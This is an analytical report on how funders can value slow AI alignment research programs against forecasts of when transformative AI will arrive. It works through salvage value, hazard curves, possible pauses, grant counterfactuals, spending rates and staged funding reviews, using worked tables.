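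A partial result is also worth more near the middle of an S-shaped success curve than at the bottom. Suppose a milestone doubles the odds that humanity avoids an AI takeover. If the probability starts at 50%, it rises to 67%. If it starts at 1%, it rises only to about 2%, and the milestone is worth about a seventeenth as much. *Success without dignity* argues that humanity isn't "stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve", so every improvement helps noticeably. A pessimist who puts the chance at 1% should value partial results much less, unless other people's work is likely to raise that chance first.

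The optimists' position also weakens the case for long programs. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction in January from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. On his new estimate, an alignment program has about a seventh as much extinction risk left to remove, so its full value falls by the same factor. If partial results are worth something, the program keeps a larger share of its value when transformative AI arrives early, but that is a share of a smaller total.

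Having a correction also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Hubinger is confident that researchers could train away easily detected faults. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* replies that people will probably die even in that easier case if governments and AI developers don't take the danger more seriously. Greenblatt, by contrast, thinks the risk depends strongly on how hard people try, which supports giving partial credit for partial effort.

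These considerations suggest different payoffs for the three slow programs introduced at the start. The payoff from reverse-engineering a neural network is closest to proportional, since researchers could use an incomplete set of tools to find some kinds of misbehaviour. The payoff from foundational theory is closer to binary if developers need the finished theorem, and S-shaped if the theory's concepts become useful before the proof is complete.

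Human intelligence amplification produces no alignment research while the children are growing up, but their later research could have partial value even if it is unfinished. In Benson-Tilsen's model, a method that exists today has a value of 0.135 if only the last of the ten research stages counts, and 0.22 if each stage is worth a tenth of the total. No way of valuing partial results can raise this above 0.36, the chance that AGI ruin has not occurred by the time the amplified people begin their research.

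### Leaving an agenda for AI to continue

Nesov argues that even a program with no hope of finishing may be worth pursuing. Once AIs are capable enough to do research, people will need to tell them what to work on. If people have developed a research agenda, they can ask AI to continue it, and they can judge its choices better because they understand the subject. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what matters. A few years of partial progress could therefore be useful even in a field that would need decades of human work.

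He applies this especially to foundational theory and decision theory. Research on interpreting or controlling language models is more likely to have practical uses soon, and the case for it depends less on this argument. The argument doesn't require any chance that AI will arrive late, so it could justify starting a slow program even if we were confident that AI would arrive early.

Hubinger's essay partly supports this. He thinks developers should use AI for much of the research on the hardest alignment problems, but that people should work on them too. People who have never done the research would not know exactly what they were automating, and could give little useful feedback on the results. He also expects automation to be gradual, so people may still be doing a large share of the work when the hardest problems arrive.

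The replies to Nesov identify several ways the inheritance could be lost. Nikola Jurkovic points out that somebody has to choose to spend AI labour on the agenda. If the leaders of the AI companies don't respect it, their AI researchers will probably never pursue it, so its authors should work on their credibility and on agreement about how the research would help. In Anthropic's *Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions*, the company's alignment team asks which present-day research AI developers will find useful, and a planner could apply the same test.

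John Wentworth doubts that the companies' approval will matter much. He says that as long as at least one leading developer sells access to its best models, outside researchers can use those models for their own agendas. Lucas Teixeira replies that the companies control most of the computing power and may keep more of it for their own projects once AI can automate research, in which case outsiders would fall behind.

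Thane Ruthenis adds that companies might stop offering their best models to the public, for instance because the models had become too useful for cyberattacks. If progress accelerated, being 90 days behind could then mean working with a far weaker model. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos for four months in 2026 makes this concern more credible than it was when they debated it in April 2025. Outsiders who depend on public access should at least subtract that kind of delay from the time they have.

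The AI also has to finish the agenda before it is too late. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold before most areas of safety research do. If this one person's forecast is right, AI may have little time to continue an agenda that humans left unfinished.

The commenter Charbel-Raphaël raises the most damaging objection, which is that the agenda may point in the wrong direction. In that case, giving it to AI could entrench a mistake, and a smaller amount of reliable guidance might be better. He also suspects that researchers who enjoy long-term theory like the argument because it lets them continue. Theory takes time away from present-day safety and policy work. He guesses that long-term research is still about ten times less useful if AI arrives early.

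This objection is strongest for the theoretical programs that Nesov most wants to defend, because conceptual work is hard to check. People might not be able to tell whether an AI had completed a theory correctly, or whether the theory was worth completing. Useful partial work would therefore include ways to test an approach as well as the approach itself, as another commenter suggests.

The most valuable results an unfinished program can leave are those that AI can't quickly produce for itself. One commenter gives the example of ageing research, where scientists have to follow people for years. AI could take over the analysis later, but it couldn't recreate the missing years of observations. By contrast, Jurkovic recommends delaying engineering-heavy projects until AI makes them much easier.

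### Entering a salvage value

The salvage value, s, is the share of a program's full value that its unfinished work keeps when the program's own researchers run out of time. A planner can estimate it by multiplying the conditions that have to hold. With invented figures, suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody assigns enough AI labour to the agenda, a 50% chance that the AI then finishes in time, and an 80% chance that the result is correct and people recognise it. Suppose also that in half of those cases the AI would have reached the same result without the earlier human work. Then

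s = 50% × 50% × 80% × 50% = 10%.

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions hold. None of these doubts is extreme, but together they produce the tenfold loss that Charbel-Raphaël guessed. The last factor is easy to forget, but the human agenda deserves no credit for a solution that AI would have found anyway. The salvage value can be negative if a bad agenda is likely to mislead the AI that inherits it.

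The milestone rule needs no change to include this. If the agenda becomes clear enough to hand over in year m, that is an early milestone worth s, and finishing the program adds the remaining 1 − s:

s × S(m) + (1 − s) × S(16).

If the handover is possible after two years and s is 10%, the constant hazard gives (10% × 0.84) + (90% × 0.25), or 0.31. The next table compares this with the result for a 32-year program that also takes two years to reach the handover point.

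| Salvage value | 16 years, rising hazard | 16 years, constant hazard | 32 years, rising hazard | 32 years, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.00002 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Even if an unfinished agenda keeps only 10% of its full value, that salvage value more than doubles the expected value of the 32-year program under the constant hazard and accounts for nearly all of it under the rising hazard. A funder who accepts the rising hazard is in effect paying for the first two years, and should ask the researchers for a clear statement of the problem, the approaches they have ruled out and a way to check proposed solutions. Continuing for another 30 years would need a separate justification.

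The two-year handover assumption is optimistic. If usefulness to AI instead grows in proportion to progress, up to a maximum salvage value of 10%, the 16-year program's expected value under the constant hazard rises only to 0.28. Nesov says people can direct AI better in areas they already understand well, which is some reason to expect this slower growth.

The AI that completes an agenda before the deadline may be the same AI that the planner has already included in the speed-up window. If the 16-year program's estimate assumes that research becomes five times as fast in the last two years, it already includes much of the work that AI would take over. The planner should then count only additional help as salvage value, such as a much larger AI workforce that takes up the agenda after the original team has disbanded.

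## A full calculation for three programs, and how to use it in funding

The corrections for AI help, pauses and partial results can change a program's estimate by very different amounts, depending on how long the program takes and what kind of work it involves. To show this, the example now has three programs. Their figures are invented, as is the 8-year median for the arrival of transformative AI.

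- The empirical program needs 4 research-years to build tools that find misbehaviour in neural networks. AI can speed up 80% of the work. Half of the program's value comes after 3 years, when the tools can find some kinds of misbehaviour, and the rest comes at the end.
- The theoretical program is the familiar one that needs 16 research-years. AI can speed up half of the work. A quarter of the value comes after 8 years, when other researchers can start to use its concepts, and the rest comes with the finished theory.
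- The program based on human intelligence amplification needs 32 years: 4 for the biology, 18 for the children to grow up and 10 for their research. AI can speed up only a tenth of this. Half of the value comes in year 27, midway through the research, and the rest in year 32.

The shares open to AI help are guesses, but their order matches Carlsmith's greater optimism about empirical research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he is also more optimistic about research that people can evaluate with formal methods, so if a theoretical program produces proofs a computer can check, AI may be able to help with more than the half assumed here.

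### Adding one correction at a time

The calculation starts with the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by the year each program would finish at today's speed. It then adds three corrections:

1. During the last year before arrival, AI makes the open share of the work five times as fast. The three programs then run 2.8, 1.7 and 1.1 times as fast overall, and gain 1.8, 0.7 and 0.1 research-years. The empirical program now finishes in time if AI takes more than 2.2 years to arrive, instead of 4.
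2. If AI has not arrived by year 4, there is a 10% chance that governments stop AI progress for ten years while alignment research continues at today's speed. This roughly follows the *AI 2040* scenario. The theoretical program needs AI to take more than 15.3 years, so its chance becomes 10% × S(5.3) + 90% × S(15.3), or 30%.
3. Each milestone counts for its share of the value. With the constant hazard, the theoretical program has a 55% chance of reaching its first milestone before AI arrives and a 30% chance of finishing. Its expected value is (25% × 55%) + (75% × 30%), or 36% of the full value.

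The table gives the results for the constant hazard and for the heavy-tailed curve b/(b + t) with b = 8. The last column gives the expected share of the program's full value, and the others give the chance that it finishes in time.

| Program | Survival curve | Today's speed | With AI help | And a possible pause | And a graded payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical, 4 years | Constant hazard | 71% | 82% | 82% | 86% |
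| Empirical, 4 years | Heavy tail | 67% | 78% | 78% | 83% |
| Theoretical, 16 years | Constant hazard | 25% | 26% | 30% | 36% |
| Theoretical, 16 years | Heavy tail | 33% | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Intelligence amplification, 32 years | Constant hazard | 6.3% | 6.3% | 7.2% | 9.1% |
| Intelligence amplification, 32 years | Heavy tail | 20% | 20% | 21% | 22% |

The pause doesn't help the empirical program, which will have finished before the pause could begin. It helps the theoretical program more than AI assistance does, even though the pause has only a 10% chance of happening.

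All three corrections raise the estimates, but other corrections would lower them. The table assumes that every program can succeed, that its results are correct and that developers adopt them at once. If the theoretical program had only a 60% chance of ever succeeding, and its early concepts were worthless without that success, its estimate would fall from 36% to 22%. That drop is larger than the combined gain from the three corrections.

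### Which assumption matters most

The order in which a planner adds the corrections affects how large each one looks. A fairer test is to start from the complete estimate and change one assumption at a time. The next table does this for the constant hazard.

| Change | Empirical | Theoretical | Intelligence amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 36% | 9% |
| No AI help | 74% | 34% | 9% |
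| No chance of a pause | 86% | 33% | 8% |
| Binary payoff | 82% | 30% | 7% |
| Rising hazard | 97% | 25% | 0.3% |
| Heavy tail | 83% | 41% | 22% |
| Median AI arrival of 12 years instead of 8 | 91% | 50% | 20% |

The empirical program depends most on AI help, which raises its chance of finishing in time by 12 percentage points. A planner can test the assumed speedup now by measuring how much faster the team works with current models.

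The theoretical program's expected share depends most on the median of the AI forecast. Using Ord's median of 12 years instead of 8 raises the share from 36% to 50%. Switching to a rising hazard lowers it from 36% to 25%, and the choice between a binary and a graded payoff changes it about half as much as the switch in hazard does.

The shape of the forecast matters most for intelligence amplification. Under three curves with the same median, the program's estimated value is 0.3%, 9% and 22% of its full value. AI help changes the estimate by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so measuring that speed-up would be wasted effort for this program.

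### Errors to check for

Most mistakes in this calculation come from using the same fact twice or from forgetting a condition. Four are easy to make with these programs:

1. **Counting the same speed-up in both the completion time and the payoff.** Suppose a planner includes a year of AI help, then also credits whatever is unfinished at arrival with 10% of its value because AI will complete it. The theoretical program's share rises from 36% to 43%. If the planner has the same AI labour in mind both times, the increase is an error.
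2. **Using a conditional forecast as an unconditional one.** A planner who forgets that the expert panel's forecast assumes AGI before 2100 gives a program that finishes in 2057 a 37.5% chance of being in time instead of 50%. Pauses can cause the opposite mistake. If the AI forecast already allows for them, adding the 10% chance again gives the theoretical program 3 percentage points too many.
3. **Treating a pause as certain.** If the ten-year pause were sure to begin in year 4 unless AI had already arrived, the theoretical program would keep 65% of its value instead of 36%, and intelligence amplification 19% instead of 9%. The mistake makes slow programs look better relative to quick ones, because the empirical program's estimate stays the same.
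4. **Subtracting more AI help than the program can use.** With a two-year window, the rule for research-years gained gives the empirical program 3.6 of the 4 it needs, as if it could finish in little more than five months. Even at 2.8 times today's speed, 4 research-years take more than 17 months. The rule works only if the program starts before the window opens.

### What a grant changes

An 86% share doesn't mean that a grant to the empirical program achieves 86% of the program's full value. Somebody else might have paid for the same work. The grant deserves credit only for the difference it makes:

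value of the grant = full value of the program × (expected share with the grant − expected share without it).

The next table compares two cases under the constant hazard. Without the grant, either the program never happens or another funder starts it two years later.

| Program | Credit if nobody else would pay | Credit if another funder would start it two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 86 points | 14 points |
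| Theoretical | 36 points | 5.5 points |
| Intelligence amplification | 9 points | 1.4 points |

If another funder would step in, the grant deserves only about a sixth as much credit. If nobody else would pay for any of the programs, a grant for intelligence amplification needs about 9.5 times the payoff per pound to match one for the empirical program. But if the empirical program would find another funder within two years and intelligence amplification would not, the grant for intelligence amplification needs only 1.5 times the payoff. When a grant only brings completion forward, *The benefit of intervening sooner* approximates its benefit as the probability density of AI's arrival multiplied by the years gained.

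Some funders already ask applicants about this. The UK's AI Security Institute offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 through its Challenge Fund and asks for proposals for "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants have a reason to claim their work meets this condition, so a funder should also ask other funders what they plan to support.

Benson-Tilsen uses the lack of other funders as an argument for intelligence amplification. In the *FAQ*, he asks whether readers would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to accelerate human intelligence amplification. He thinks people who correctly judge one field to be more important all fund it, because nobody has a list of what everyone else is funding.

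If returns were logarithmic, the third person on one program would add a thousand times as much as the 3,000th person on another of equal value. That would easily outweigh the difference between a 9% and an 86% share. But the head counts were chosen for effect, and a logarithmic model is least reliable for a field of two or three people, who may be too few to finish anything. His broader point about coordination is sound. A funder should compare what the next pound would achieve in each field, not the fields as a whole.

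Benson-Tilsen also compares research grants with campaigns for a pause. If humanity has only one long-term plan for avoiding disaster, he argues, completing it a year sooner is worth as much as making a pause last a year longer. The two are equal because each replaces the survival function's value S(t) with S(t − 1). But if several programs are unfinished, a pause helps them all, while a grant usually speeds up only one.

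### Projects that take five to ten years

Ord applied this kind of reasoning to his own work. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, he thought there was no time to write another. In his essay for Forethought, he says he probably gave that argument too much weight, since a five-year project like another book would keep about 80% of its expected value.

He guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next one.

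The curve fitted to Ord's forecast earlier supports this. It gives a 79% chance that transformative AI has not arrived by year 5, and a 57% chance that it has not arrived by year 10. A project that takes 5 to 10 years therefore has to be only 1.3 to 1.7 times as valuable as one that produces results within a year. On that test alone, Ord's "half the time" looks cautious.

The guess also has to account for a second disadvantage of waiting. Ord expects more people to work on AI safety and governance later, so direct work done now fills a bigger gap. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. If it made present work twice as valuable, the longer project would have to be 2.5 to 3.5 times as good as the quick one, and many fewer long projects would qualify.

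The rule of thumb doesn't apply to all slow programs. On Ord's curve, a 32-year program has a 28% chance of finishing in time, so it has to be 3.6 times as valuable as the quick project before any allowance for neglect. A program could be that much more valuable, but the 28% comes from a part of the forecast where Ord's stated dates are far apart.

In the interview with Wiblin, Ord accepts that work aimed at early arrival has special advantages, such as preparing for the period when society is least ready. He still recommends a balanced portfolio and rejects blanket advice to choose only projects that produce results quickly. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) goes further, arguing that funders' money probably has more leverage over takeover risk if AI arrives around 2035 than if it arrives by 2027.

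### How fast to spend the money

A funder also has to decide how much to spend each year and how much to keep. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice. In the model, a single funder controls all the money intended for AI risk and can spend it on research or on influence over AI developers, for example through personal contacts or new policies. Unspent money earns a return.

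The model calculates the spending schedule that gives the highest chance of a good outcome when AGI arrives. It needs around 40 inputs, including these:

- The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows 20% a year at first and 8.5% a year later.
- Spending has strongly diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget makes research accumulate only 23% faster, and doubling the influence budget gains only 15% more influence.
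- Old research loses about 3% of its value each year. Influence fades much faster and halves in 2.8 years.
- The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. If AGI had arrived in 2022, it would have been 25% if the problem is easy, 10% if it is of medium difficulty and 4% if it is hard.
- A discount of 2% a year covers other disasters that could make the work useless.

The next table gives the approximate share of its capital that the funder should spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030.

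| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and estimated that funders were spending at most 3%. They recommended spending up to 35% a year if AGI is near and the problem is hard, because the funder then has little time to reach the steep part of the success curve. If the problem is hard but AGI is far away, saving is better.

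The 35% depends on being fairly sure about the scenario. Cook later treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain and looked for a schedule that worked well across many combinations of them. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These figures are rough because he used few samples, but a funder with a broad forecast should start from them rather than from the 35%.

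Both results depend on inputs that Cook chose quickly, by his own account spending as little as five minutes on some of them. His estimate of the starting capital soon proved wrong because it included the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks after the article appeared. The amount changes the model's recommendation. A funder with a tenth of the money should save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, while one with ten times as much should spend far faster. The pledges by Anthropic's founders could now push the answer toward faster spending.

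The model also leaves out research that other people fund. Cook and Corlouer consider this its biggest weakness, especially if AGI arrives late. By then others may have done much of the work, so the model probably overestimates the value of the funder's spending in the distant future.

The results give only limited support to slow programs. When AGI is likely to arrive soon, holding money back for the futures in which it arrives late is rarely optimal in the model. It can be optimal if success is currently very unlikely, a few decades of work would make it much more likely, and the discount rate is low. Faster spending also does better in the model when research is highly serial, so that each advance makes the next one more expensive. Cook and Corlouer found this last result surprising and had not yet explained it.

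A funder that spends quickly can run out of money before a slow program finishes. Without investment returns, a funder that spends 35% of its remaining capital each year has about 1% left after ten years, when the theoretical program still needs six years of salaries. The funder would have to set aside the money for those salaries at the start. A funder that spends 5% a year still has about 60% after ten years and can decide then whether to pay for them.

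### Funding in stages

Deciding later is valuable because a funder learns more about a program as it runs. Suppose the theoretical program costs £1 million a year and has a 40% chance of resting on a fatal mistake. A review after four years would catch such a mistake three times out of four and would never reject a sound program. Ignoring the chance that transformative AI arrives first, committing to all 16 years costs £16 million and gives a 60% chance of success. Stopping after a bad review lowers the average cost to £12.4 million without reducing the chance of success.

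In practice, reviews also reject some good work. If this one wrongly stopped a tenth of sound programs, the chance of success would fall to 54% and the average cost to £11.7 million. Each million pounds would still buy a larger chance of success than under the full commitment. But this advantage depends on spending the saved money elsewhere before transformative AI arrives, since money left over afterwards may be worth very little.

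Delays between stages can waste part of the gain. Under the constant hazard, each six-month gap in funding lowers the program's chance of finishing in time by a relative 4% or so, and three gaps lower it by about 12%. The funder should therefore hold each review while the team still has money. A team that may lose its funding every few years will also find it harder to keep people whom AI companies want to hire.

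The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is an example of a funder that changed course between stages. Part of its Safeguarded AI programme would have developed AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. It then planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit for the main phase, which would run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027 with technical milestones and quarterly reports.

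The agency cancelled the main phase shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple, who runs the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary AI progress would soon provide many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop. The programme's revised thesis confirms that ARIA moved the money for this reason, and Dalrymple widened the work on tools for mathematically checking software, hardware and AI systems.

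In this report's terms, faster AI progress raised the expected result without the grant. It also shortened the time available, which Dalrymple gives as a reason to prefer work that has an effect sooner. A funder who had updated only the AI arrival date would have missed the first of these two reasons for cancelling.

Dalrymple already thought the agency would probably choose none of the applicants, but he says it hadn't occurred to him that he could stop the selection until a colleague suggested it. Agreeing in advance when to reconsider a grant, and what would end it, makes stopping harder to overlook. The next table lists a suggested first review for each of the three programs.

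| Program | First review | What to find out | Estimate to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | After 1 year | Whether developers, or AI systems working for them, would now build the same tools anyway | Expected share without the grant |
| Theoretical | After 4 years | Whether the team can state the problem precisely, and whether outside experts have found a fatal mistake | Chance of ever succeeding, and years of work left |
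| Intelligence amplification | After 4 years, when the biology should be ready | Whether the method works safely, and how much probability forecasters still give to late arrival | Years left, and the survival function |

The same four years without transformative AI can lead to different decisions. If intelligence amplification is on schedule by then, it will have 28 years to go. Its chance of finishing in time will have risen from 6% to 9% under the constant hazard and from 20% to 30% under the heavy tail, but will still be close to zero under a rising hazard. The funder therefore needs the latest evidence on whether AI progress is speeding up, as well as a progress report from the biologists.

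Some events justify a new estimate before the next review. The deadline changes if a pause becomes law or is repealed. If AI becomes good at conceptual research, the theoretical program may need far fewer calendar years, and the funder should check whether the planned human work is still the best use of the money. If a large new donor enters the field, the original funder gets less credit for grants the new donor would have made anyway, and can support something else instead.
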